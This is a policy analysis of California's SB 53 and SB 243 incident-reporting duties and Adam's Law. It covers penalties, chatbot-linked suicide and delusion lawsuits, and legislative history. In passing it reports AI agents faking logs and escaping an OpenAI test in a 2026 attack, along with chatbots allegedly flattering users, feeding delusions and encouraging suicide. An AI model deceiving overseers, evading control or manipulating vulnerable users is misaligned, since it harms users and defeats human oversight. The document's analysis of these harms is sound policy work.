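
Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

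The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report incidents. If the drug-discovery laboratory with $200 million in revenue concealed a death, it would break the law but owe no penalty under this section. Exempting small companies here is odd because reporting a death takes an afternoon, far less work than writing a framework, and a death is just as serious whatever the developer's revenue.

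The penalty is small for large developers. One violation would cost a company with revenue just above $500 million at most 0.2% of that revenue, and a company with revenue of $20 billion at most 0.005%. A public lawsuit accusing a company of hiding an AI accident might well cost it more in lost customers than the penalty itself.

SB 53 excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to report an incident. A developer that sincerely concluded that a model's deception did not show "materially increased" catastrophic risk could therefore still owe a penalty if a court disagreed, though the court could set it low. This gives a cautious company a reason to report doubtful cases, especially since the report will not be public.

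The attorney general first has to find out that a report is missing. Employees are the most likely source, but LawAI identifies two weaknesses in their protection from retaliation. The protection does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for a missing incident report. An employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages, which may deter a company more than the fine.

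So far, outsiders have started the public disputes over compliance with SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

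The Midas Project made further allegations against OpenAI in September. In May, the company had published a framework that promised to assign each new model a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released major models without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. If a court found three, the penalty could reach $3 million. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

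The Midas Project could make these allegations because the framework and each model's safety documents are public, so anyone can compare them. Nobody outside a company can make the same comparison for incidents. Public documents don't show when a developer has failed to report an incident, and if OES has received a report, a watchdog cannot request it to check whether the developer described the event accurately.

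### Lawsuits under SB 243

SB 243 lets anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation sue the operator for a court order, attorney's fees and damages. The damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator violated the law three times, a victim with $10,000 in medical bills could recover $10,000, while a victim who suffered a real injury but could prove no financial loss could recover $3,000. In a case like those that prompted the law, actual damages would probably far exceed the fixed sum.

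Private lawsuits are much better suited to enforcing SB 243's safety duties than its reporting duty. If a chatbot had no crisis protocol and a user attempted suicide after telling it about his plans, he could argue that a referral might have prevented the attempt. If the operator also failed to send its yearly count to the Office of Suicide Prevention, that failure would hardly have caused his injury. His lawyers might use it as evidence that the operator neglected its duties, but he would have difficulty recovering $1,000 for it.

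Courts sometimes treat being denied information as an injury when a law entitles a person to it. A researcher or suicide prevention group deprived of the SB 243 data might make this argument, but the law requires operators to report to OSP, not to the public, and OSP can post only what it has received. They would have a stronger case against OSP if the office received reports and refused to post them.

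Public prosecutors may also be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys sue over business practices that violate other laws, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An operator's repeated failure to report could plausibly qualify, since SB 243's duties and remedies add to those in other laws. Prosecutors might also use the law against a small frontier developer that concealed an incident, but the developer could reply that the Legislature deliberately limited SB 53's penalties to large companies. The penalty for a single missing chatbot report would not cover the cost of a lawsuit, so a prosecutor who sued would more likely want a court order requiring the operator to file.

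## Harms that neither report would record

A chatbot could contribute to a user's death without anyone having to report the death to California. SB 243's count includes any crisis referrals the user received, but not what happened afterward. SB 53 covers deaths, but mainly those from events such as a weapons attack or loss of control over a model. The table applies both laws to four cases, assuming the chatbot's operator falls under SB 243 and the chatbot runs on a frontier model.

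| Case | SB 53 report to OES | SB 243 report to OSP |
|---|---|---|
| One user dies by suicide after long conversations | Probably none | Any crisis referrals, but not the death |
| Sixty such deaths in a year, linked to one model | Probably none | Any crisis referrals, but not the deaths |
| A user attacks somebody else with an ordinary weapon | Probably none | Nothing, unless the user also expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm |
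| A user develops delusions or dependence without mentioning self-harm | None | Nothing |

### One death

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom Adam's Law is named, died in 2025, before either reporting law took effect. His parents allege in their lawsuit that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and that it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, according to Fortune (2025). Tech Policy Press reports that, according to the complaint, he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing reported by Insurance Journal (2025), it said that he had shown risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times.

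If the same conversations took place today, the number of referrals they added to SB 243's count would depend on when OpenAI's settings triggered a crisis notice. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 allegedly scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. A notice after every flagged message would add 377 referrals, while a 90% cutoff would add only 23. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 can't be used as the count because it includes advice to talk to a trusted person, which is not a crisis referral. The conversations also continued into a new calendar year, so the referrals would be split between two annual reports.

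Neither report would mention that he died. OpenAI could not volunteer this in its SB 243 report, since the California Legislature limited that report to "only the information listed" in the statute. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would have made operators report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. That figure might have drawn attention to conversations like his, although many of ChatGPT's 1,275 alleged mentions of suicide were presumably replies to something he had said.

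SB 53 might not cover the model in the family's complaint, which is GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, nine months before the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed the computing threshold. If the estimate is right, GPT-4o was not a frontier model, and SB 53 would not require a report of any harm it caused.

With a newer model, the closest category is loss of control, because a single death is enough. On a broad reading, a developer loses control when a model encourages suicide despite training meant to prevent it, and would have to report a death that the model caused. A narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, since OpenAI could have ended the conversations or closed the account at any time, and its software was allegedly flagging messages as they arrived. A developer would probably conclude that it had nothing to report,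 especially if it disputed that the model caused the death. Raine's parents could still report the death to OES, though OES could ignore the report.

### Sixty deaths in a year

Suppose 60 users of one model die by suicide over twelve months after similar conversations. This exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, but the law counts only deaths that arise from a single incident, and these users talked to the model separately and died on different days. A lawyer could argue that one faulty update was the incident that led to all the deaths. The argument would be fairly strong if the deaths clustered in the weeks after the update, but much weaker if they were spread over a year and several versions of the model.

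Even if that argument succeeded, the model would also have to do one of the things on SB 53's list. The closest item is conduct that would be murder if a human did it, but California treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate felony, which is not on the list. So the developer would probably have no duty to report under this category, even if all 60 users died on the same evening.

The chatbot report would show almost nothing about the 60 deaths. If each of those users had received 100 referral notices, the total would be 6,000, less than 0.01% of the roughly 70 million a year estimated earlier for ChatGPT worldwide.

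Counting the users who died would not reveal the pattern either. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of a service's 900 million users would die by suicide annually even if its chatbot had no effect. To find 60 deaths to which the chatbot contributed, somebody would have to compare individual conversations and check, for example, whether the same version had stopped offering a hotline after several hours. Neither OES nor OSP receives the records needed to do this.

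In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge that the number of lawsuits over suicide and other self-harm linked to ChatGPT could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Not all of these suits involve a death, and no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused the alleged harms.

### Violence against somebody else

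In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths. One alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, and the other that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose." These are allegations that the chatbot fed a delusion, not that it helped him plan the killing.

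SB 243 does not require a crisis referral when a user threatens someone else. If a user in Soelberg's position talked only about his mother, his conversations would add nothing to the operator's count of referrals. If he also talked about ending his own life, the operator would count the resulting referrals the same way it would for a user who harmed nobody.

SB 53 would probably not require a report either. A human killed Adams, and the developer could still stop or correct its model. More direct help from the chatbot would not necessarily change this. If a user planned a shooting with a chatbot's help and killed 60 people at a concert, the developer would have no duty to report it as a materialized catastrophic risk. The shooting would be a single incident with more than 50 deaths, but a gun is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the killer would be human, and the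 model would not have escaped anyone's control.

That limit is defensible, because people planned shootings long before chatbots existed, and the Legislature was trying to identify dangers that frontier models add. But it means OES would not learn from the developer whether its model gave the killer tactical advice, or whether the company noticed his plans beforehand.

### Delusions and dependence

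Some plaintiffs allege harm that involves neither death nor self-injury. The suits against OpenAI include claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and contributed to users' psychological deterioration, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes part of the problem to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users, which models acquire through training on human feedback. It cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The study suggests that chatbots' flattery can affect people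 who are not especially vulnerable, though it did not show that chatbots cause delusions.

A man could spend four months discussing physics with a chatbot that tells him he has discovered a new law of nature, then quit his job and stop speaking to his family. If he never mentions self-harm, the operator issues no crisis referral to report under SB 243. SB 53 does not apply because nobody has died or suffered a bodily injury, and his lost wages are not property damage. Neither state office would receive any record of his case.

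Dependence would be hard to report even under a broader law. According to figures the committee cites, about a quarter of teenagers use companion chatbots at least weekly and 11% use them daily. Many users value the chatbots for comfort and constant availability, so a count of heavy users would include many people who are doing well. A useful report would need a clinical standard for harmful dependence, and operators would have to ask users about their sleep, work and relationships to apply it. These difficulties are a good reason to leave dependence out of a simple yearly count, though they don't make the harm less serious.

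### What lawsuits, police and coroners can supply

One reply is that other institutions already deal with individual deaths. Coroners determine how people died, police investigate possible crimes, and families can sue. A lawsuit can produce far more information about a particular death than SB 243's report can. The Raine complaint includes counts of what the user and the chatbot each said and confidence scores from OpenAI's detector, details that OSP will never receive from an operator. A court can also hear both sides on whether the chatbot caused the death, a question that neither office that receives the reports has the power to resolve.

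But lawsuits provide an incomplete sample, because their number depends on who sues as well as on how many people suffer harm. A family has to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered and be willing to spend years in court. Lawyers also have more reason to sue a rich company than an app with five employees. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge did at least coordinate 13 similar cases, including those over Raine and Soelberg, partly so that the parties could share evidence, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). More suits have followed. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization representing plaintiffs, announced one over the death of a 15-year-old.

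Much of the evidence also stays private. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal and said that the Raine family had quoted only selected excerpts, according to The Decoder. The public therefore cannot check either side's account. A settlement can also end a case before a trial tests the evidence, as happened with the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III's death.

Coroners and police see deaths that never lead to a lawsuit, but they examine each one separately. A coroner can establish that a death was a suicide without reading months of chat logs, and police usually have little reason to continue once they rule out a crime. Sixty coroners in different counties might each reach a correct finding without realizing that the deaths all involved the same model.

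A duty to report users' deaths could cover only those the operator learns about, perhaps from relatives or the press, because an operator often cannot tell whether a user has died or stopped using the app. Companies would also hesitate to report a death if doing so implied that they were to blame. United States drug regulation avoids this second problem by requiring drug makers to report serious and unexpected adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug was the cause. California could similarly ask operators to report a possible link between a chatbot and a death without requiring them to decide whether the chatbot contributed to it.

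### What Adam's Law changes for children

Adam's Law does not create such a report. It leaves SB 243's annual report unchanged and concentrates on preventing harm to users under 18. Its duties begin in stages:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operators must determine users' ages or plan to treat every user as a child |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols for children and most other safeguards begin |
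| 1 January 2028 | The attorney general must have a channel for consumer complaints |
| 1 January 2029 | Operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must have completed a first audit of existing chatbots |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

An operator that allows children to use its chatbots must assess the risk of harm to them before releasing a new or substantially modified one. According to the text on GovBuddy, the assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarize its test results, explain its methods and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. It must also publish a general description of its safeguards, but it does not have to send the assessment to the state.

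Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, giving disproportionate praise, or encouraging a child to hurt other people or rely on it for emotional support. These requirements would cover some of the conduct alleged in cases about delusions. SB 243's crisis referrals don't address any of these problems.

Each operator that allows children must also have a crisis protocol. If the operator determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Operators can therefore choose the crisis line and not alert a parent, although CalMatters reported that they must alert parents. An operator must not notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, for example if the parent is violent.

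The closest thing to an incident report is the notice an operator must give a parent, if practicable, when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The operator must also preserve the relevant conversations, but it does not have to tell OSP, the attorney general or any other state office. If a case like Raine's happened in late 2027, the parents would have a better chance of obtaining the transcripts, but the state might still learn of the death from their lawsuit. An operator could also argue that it owed the parents no notice because it did not know the conversations had caused the death.

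Two new channels would let other people raise concerns. Operators that allow children must give third parties, such as a teacher or a friend, a way to report child safety incidents to them, but the operators have no duty to forward these reports to the state. Consumers will also be able to complain directly to the attorney general, whose office could notice a pattern if many families described similar conversations. But the law does not require the attorney general to investigate each complaint or publish a count.

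Independent auditors must check whether operators follow the law, normally every two years, and also before an operator releases a major change that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section. The second takes effect if AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, is in force by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the governor signed the bill and that it was filed on 9 September, which puts it on course to meet that date.

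The operator must send the attorney general a summary of each audit within 30 business days of receiving it, and post a more general summary on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only by requesting it for cause, and must keep it confidential. OSP receives none of these documents under the law. An audit could show that a crisis detector works badly, which the referral count cannot. But people who read that count may see only the general summary of the audit.

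Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over missing or inadequate safeguards, such as a weak crisis protocol. The child cannot sue over a failure to notify parents after a death or to provide a channel for third-party reports, so enforcement of both duties depends mainly on prosecutors.

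### What remains uncovered for adults

Adults keep the crisis referrals and the right to sue that SB 243 gives to users of any age. They can probably also use the attorney general's complaint channel, since the law opens it to "consumers" and does not limit it to complaints about children. Some may benefit from the protections for minors, because an operator that does not determine users' ages must apply those protections, including the crisis protocol and the measures against emotional reliance, to everyone.

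An operator can avoid most of these duties by barring children altogether. Its remaining duties under Adam's Law are then to check ages and describe publicly how it does so, as Eichen and Leong explain. An adults-only companion app would need no child risk assessment or child safety audit, and it could still encourage the emotional dependence that the law discourages for children. Soelberg was an adult, so these safeguards would have covered him only if his chatbot's operator had applied them to every user.

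AB 1988, the stalled bill on crisis expressions, would have covered adults and threats against other people. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a warning after a user's first crisis expression. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have stopped replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation and decided what to do, which could include notifying the authorities. The bill's yearly report to OSP would have covered the crisis expressions, the pauses and the actions that followed. A user who threatened his mother could have appeared in those figures before he hurt her. The man with the imaginary law of physics would not have appeared, because he never expressed an intent to harm anyone.

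## How the two bills were written and amended

SB 53 and SB 243 had different authors and responded to different problems. The bills already named different recipients for reports when Assembly committees heard them on consecutive days in July 2025, and opponents then won changes to each bill separately. No known public document records a decision by California's lawmakers to split AI harms between two reporting systems. A month before the hearings, an expert group convened by the governor had recommended a single state system for reporting harm from AI, but its advice on reporting did not mention companion chatbots.

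### The single system in the California Report

Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the report's authors included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The three led a working group that published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill.

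*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* devotes a chapter to "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting reports of harm after a product is in use. The working group wanted the government to run the system, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It recommended starting with "a tightly defined set of harms", because systems in other fields had sometimes accepted so many kinds of report that the important ones were hard to find. Officials would review the reports regularly and widen the criteria if they found new dangers. The group suggested that lawmakers consider letting agencies widen the criteria themselves, but under SB 53 only the Legislature can do so.

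The group's chapter on thresholds is about which companies a law should cover. The group did not propose a number of deaths or an amount of damage that would trigger a report. It advised against general measures of company size, such as employee count, because a small firm can build a powerful model. It thought training compute worked best as a first filter. It also saw promise in measures of a model's effects, such as its number of users, although these are harder to obtain. Unlike SB 53's computing test, a threshold based on users could have covered the developer of a small model behind a popular companion app.

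The working group considered present harms as well as catastrophes. The first benefit it listed was better identification of "near-term, potentially unanticipated, sociotechnical harms", meaning harms from how people and institutions use a technology. It suggested defining incidents by their results, such as material harm to life, physical property or financial interests, so that officials would not have to predict every cause. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would fit that description much better than it fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

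Throughout the chapter, the group described a single reporting system. The office running it would share reports with agencies that had expertise in particular harms, and those agencies could act under their existing powers. Under this design, the office could have received a report of a death linked to a chatbot and passed it to the Department of Public Health. The group also wanted organizations that document AI's effects to consolidate reports "to avoid reporting fatigue due to multiple fragmented processes".

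The group made that remark while discussing efforts to track AI incidents in general, including a monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds from news reports. It did not compare one state system with two. The remark is still the closest thing in the record to an argument against having two systems, although the systems the group cited as models from other fields were separate ones for aircraft, vaccines and computer security.

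### SB 53 and the change of recipient

Three outside organizations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, formally promoted Wiener's SB 53 as its sponsors. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May 2025. According to a Senate floor analysis, the Assembly later added the duty to report incidents. The text of 8 July, three weeks after the California Report, included it. The Secure AI Project and its allies told lawmakers that the bill carried out the report's recommendation to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public.

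Other supporters included Anthropic, the University of California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Anthropic argued that without the bill, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Software Alliance opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress objected partly to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047, not SB 53.

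The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose SB 53 unless the Legislature amended it. They quoted the California Report's warning about thresholds based on company size and argued that the bill neglected dangerous models from small firms. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation and pointed out that a developer might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days.

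The reporting duty changed substantially over the summer:

| | Text of 8 July | Amendments agreed for the 16 July hearing | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | Attorney general | Attorney general | OES |
| **Who must report** | Developers above the computing threshold | Only those that also have revenue above $100 million | Developers above the computing threshold |
| **Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk** | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
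| **Theft of model weights** | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Same | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| **Loss of control** | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Essentially the same | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| **Deception of the developer** | Reportable without evidence of greater catastrophic risk | Same | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
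| **Independent audits** | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |

Wiener and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed on the July amendments, which made the bill stricter by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The amendments also added the 24-hour warning, the yearly summary and a fifth kind of incident. Under this fifth kind, a developer would have had to report a model when it first crossed a danger threshold the developer had set, even if the model had not harmed anyone.

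By September the bill no longer included the fifth kind of incident or the audits. The committee said that several significant changes since July were meant "to address opposition concerns". They included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing whistleblower protection for contractors. The July text would have made developers' assessments of risk from internal use public, but the September text replaced them with confidential summaries for OES. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weaker bill to lobbying by the technology industry. However, the September text was stricter than the July amendments in one respect, because it again required developers with little revenue to report incidents.

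The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack of 2026. The agents' faked logs would have been strong evidence of deception, and OpenAI could not have argued that the logs showed no greater risk of catastrophe. The attack might also have qualified as a loss of control, because the cost of the engineers' time could count as financial damage. The dispute over whether the law covered the attack is therefore largely about conditions that the Legislature added between July and September.

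Another edit affected harms that build up over time. In July, the deaths in a catastrophic risk could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only "a single incident" remained. The longer phrase would have made it easier to add up deaths on different days, such as 60 suicides among the users of one model. Those suicides still would not necessarily have been reportable, because the model also had to have one of the bill's listed dangerous capabilities.

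The committee gave no reason for replacing the attorney general with OES. In July it had asked whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat, but it dealt with that concern by requiring the 24-hour warning to law enforcement, which it thought could respond faster. In September the committee repeated this reasoning almost word for word, with OES in place of the attorney general. Speed is therefore a poor explanation for the change, since the committee thought OES might also be too slow.

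Cost and existing expertise are more plausible reasons for the change. The attorney general's Department of Justice said it would need new funding for the work, while OES already housed the cybersecurity center that now runs the reporting portal. But no known document gives either fact as the reason. The Senate floor analysis of 12 September still included the Department of Justice's cost estimate and had none for OES, so it does not show that lawmakers compared the two.

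### SB 243 and the change in what operators count

Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, with Senator Josh Becker as joint author, and it had no outside sponsor. According to a legislative analysis for the Assembly Judiciary Committee, its supporters in July included the American Academy of Pediatrics California, two psychiatrists' associations, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California. The three business groups that wanted changes to SB 53 opposed SB 243, as did the Civil Justice Association of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

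The version of 3 July would have made operators report to OSP how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users' conversations and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. Independent auditors would have checked whether operators followed the law, and operators would have had to publish a summary of the results. The bill also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use. Every user would have received a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot was not human.

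The Judiciary Committee warned that the two counts might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The committee saw a similar risk in making operators identify and count users' statements about suicide. But it thought SB 243 was more limited than the earlier law and that the state had a compelling interest in detecting suicide risk. The committee noted that Padilla was interested in narrowing the requirement.

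By September, SB 243 had been amended to make operators count the crisis referrals they issued instead of the suicidal thoughts they detected. The change fits the committee's advice, because an operator can count its own referrals without reporting how many users talked about suicide. The free speech concern is the best-documented explanation for the change, though no known document confirms it. Industry opponents had also complained that the reporting requirements were too onerous. If the free speech explanation is right, lawmakers chose a less informative number partly because it was easier to defend in court.

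The California Legislature's floor analysis of the 4 September text describes further cuts. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors, and exempted certain smart speakers and video game characters. The restriction on unpredictable rewards had also disappeared. These amendments cost the bill some of its support. The analysis quotes a withdrawal letter from the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, which gave four reasons:

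- The bill required fewer reminders and weaker protection from sexual content, and operators could avoid duties toward minors by claiming not to know their ages.
- It exempted video games in which chatbots were already causing problems for children, and smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa products.
- It no longer required independent audits.
- Operators would not have to report until July 2027.

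The group concluded that the bill had become "little more than value signaling". It did not object to counting referrals instead of detected crises, even though this made the report much less informative. The floor analysis does not name any other group that withdrew, and it still includes a letter of support from the Transparency Coalition, which described how companion chatbots can draw young people away from human company.

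TechNet and its allies remained opposed after the September amendments. They argued that the definition of a companion chatbot was still too broad, and asked whether a chatbot that helps someone practice for an interview would meet that person's social needs. They also objected to private lawsuits and wanted a single enforcer, such as the attorney general.

The July text already named OSP as the recipient, and the September amendments kept it. Neither analysis explains why Padilla chose it, but a suicide prevention office is an obvious place to send data about suicidal users. The Department of Public Health told lawmakers that its existing staff could collect and publish the data, so there was no financial reason to choose another recipient.

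### Why the duties ended up apart

The evidence that the two kinds of harm were separated deliberately is very weak. A deliberate decision would probably have left some trace, such as a committee comparing the two duties or a bill's author explaining why they belonged in different offices. No such trace is publicly known, nor is any proposal to join the duties. Private correspondence might still contain either, particularly from the weeks before 5 September, when OES replaced the attorney general in SB 53.

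Lawmakers knew of both bills but overlooked the connection between them. Padilla voted for SB 53 in the Senate, and Wiener voted for SB 243. The Assembly privacy committee heard both bills, and one of its consultants, John Bennett, prepared analyses of both in September. In his analysis of SB 53, he discussed people's "intimate social bonds" with chatbots as a way for powerful companies to spread propaganda, but he did not mention SB 243. At least four organizations supported both bills at some point and three business groups sought changes to both, so any of them could have suggested a single system.

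The best argument that lawmakers deliberately created separate reporting systems is that they clearly wanted SB 53 to cover only extreme harms. In July the committee wrote of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk that "only the most dire situations are captured", so individual suicides were outside the bill's main purpose. But SB 53 could have had exactly the same limits if Padilla had never introduced SB 243, so those limits don't show that lawmakers chose to create a separate system for the harms it left out.

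Ordinary legislative practice best explains why there were two bills. Wiener was returning to a subject on which Newsom had vetoed his earlier bill, Padilla was responding to the deaths of teenagers, and committees analyzed the bills one at a time. The evidence for this explanation is strong for the bills themselves. It is only circumstantial for the choice of who receives the reports, although both bills send them to existing offices whose work was related to the harm in question.

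California's single-subject rule probably did not force lawmakers to write two bills. The state constitution limits each statute to one subject, but courts allow a statute to combine reasonably related provisions. SB 53 combined incident reporting with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. A single bill on reporting harm from AI could probably have covered both loss of control over models and suicidal chatbot users.

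In July 2025, SB 53 still sent incident reports to the attorney general, and industry opponents of SB 243 wanted the attorney general to enforce SB 243 in place of private lawsuits. If the Legislature had accepted their request and kept the attorney general as the recipient of SB 53's reports, the same office would have received reports of the most serious AI incidents and policed chatbot safety. The yearly referral count would still have gone to OSP. Nobody is known to have pointed out this possibility at the time.

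Bargaining is the explanation with the strongest documentary support, but it explains how the Legislature narrowed each bill, not why there were two. In early July, before the September concessions, SB 53 and SB 243 already directed reports to separate recipients. The concessions made the bills more different by tying SB 53 more closely to injuries and SB 243 more closely to notices. Both bills also lost the independent audits that could have shown whether companies were following the rules.

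## Arguments for one reporting system and for two

Few people have argued directly about whether California should have one AI reporting system or two. The California Report described a single system but did not compare it with two separate ones. Industry groups, state legislators and federal officials have since made related arguments about auditors, a combined bill in Utah and the federal government's power over state laws. Other arguments, including that the two reporting duties differ in speed, secrecy and scale, follow from the text of SB 53 and SB 243 but have no known advocate.

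### The case for two systems

The two kinds of report take different expertise to interpret. An official reading about forged activity logs needs to know how developers monitor their models, while one reading a count of crisis referrals needs to know how suicidal people look for help. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar point in 2026 about a proposed seven-member commission that would have set standards for AI audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the chamber argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and the other fields that use AI.

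An office does not need to employ every kind of expert if it can forward reports to agencies with the right expertise, as the California Report proposed. The Little Hoover Commission, which reviews how California's state government works, supported the commission that the chamber criticized. It had earlier recommended a central council to oversee the state's own use of AI. But forwarding reports works only if the person who opens a report recognizes what matters in it. For example, a cybersecurity specialist might treat a report about a user who has stopped sleeping as a routine complaint.

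The two duties also differ in urgency. Officials may have to act within hours if a model is still breaking into hospital computer systems, whereas SB 243's count covers a year that has already ended. In a shared office, emergencies might repeatedly delay the yearly work. The difference in urgency is a good reason for separate deadlines but a weak one for separate offices, since many agencies handle both urgent and routine work. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, receives urgent reports of serious, unexpected side effects and periodic reports of the others.

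A better reason for two offices is that incident reports and referral totals need different levels of secrecy. Publishing an incident report could help an attacker. Referral totals wouldn't, and they are useful mainly because the public can see them. Keeping them in separate offices prevents OSP from publishing a secret report by mistake and OES from withholding public totals out of habit. A law for a single office could set a different disclosure rule for each kind of document, but the office might still be as cautious with the totals as with the reports, especially if staff got in trouble for releasing too much but not for releasing too little.

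The two kinds of harm are also hard to compare on one scale. Suppose officials ranked reports by expected deaths. A model's escape during a test, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a million deaths, would score 10, and one confirmed suicide would score 1. If the chance were instead 1 in 10 million, the escape would score 0.1 and rank below the suicide. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of 100, so the ranking would depend mostly on a guess.

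With two offices, however, the Legislature still compares the two kinds of harm whenever it decides how much money each office gets, though it need not explain its reasoning. A single office could avoid ranking suicides against cyberattacks by keeping two lists, each with its own staff.

Finally, two bills can draw support from two coalitions. On 4 September 2026 Scott Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois to call for a safety pact among the leading AI companies, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the three had each written a frontier law and were responding to the Hugging Face attack. The other coalition includes child-safety groups, which were among the critics whose backlash stopped two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks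 Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*. Each group may find it easier to pass its own bill than to agree on a shared one, and if one bill fails, the other can still pass. But a joint bill could win votes from both groups, as a Utah legislator hoped in 2026.

### The case for one system

The same company, and even the same model, can cause both kinds of harm. OpenAI faces lawsuits over suicides and also ran the test from which its models escaped. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored one bill on frontier models and another on chatbots. He told Deseret News (2026) that both bills "come from the same place", because AI was already shaping children's lives and the rules had not caught up. In a floor debate on the frontier bill, he said that a company trying to beat a competitor had ignored its own safety protocols and rushed out the chatbot that a teenager named Adam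 used. If that is true, a rushed release contributed to Adam's death, and the same haste could let through a model that helps someone build a weapon.

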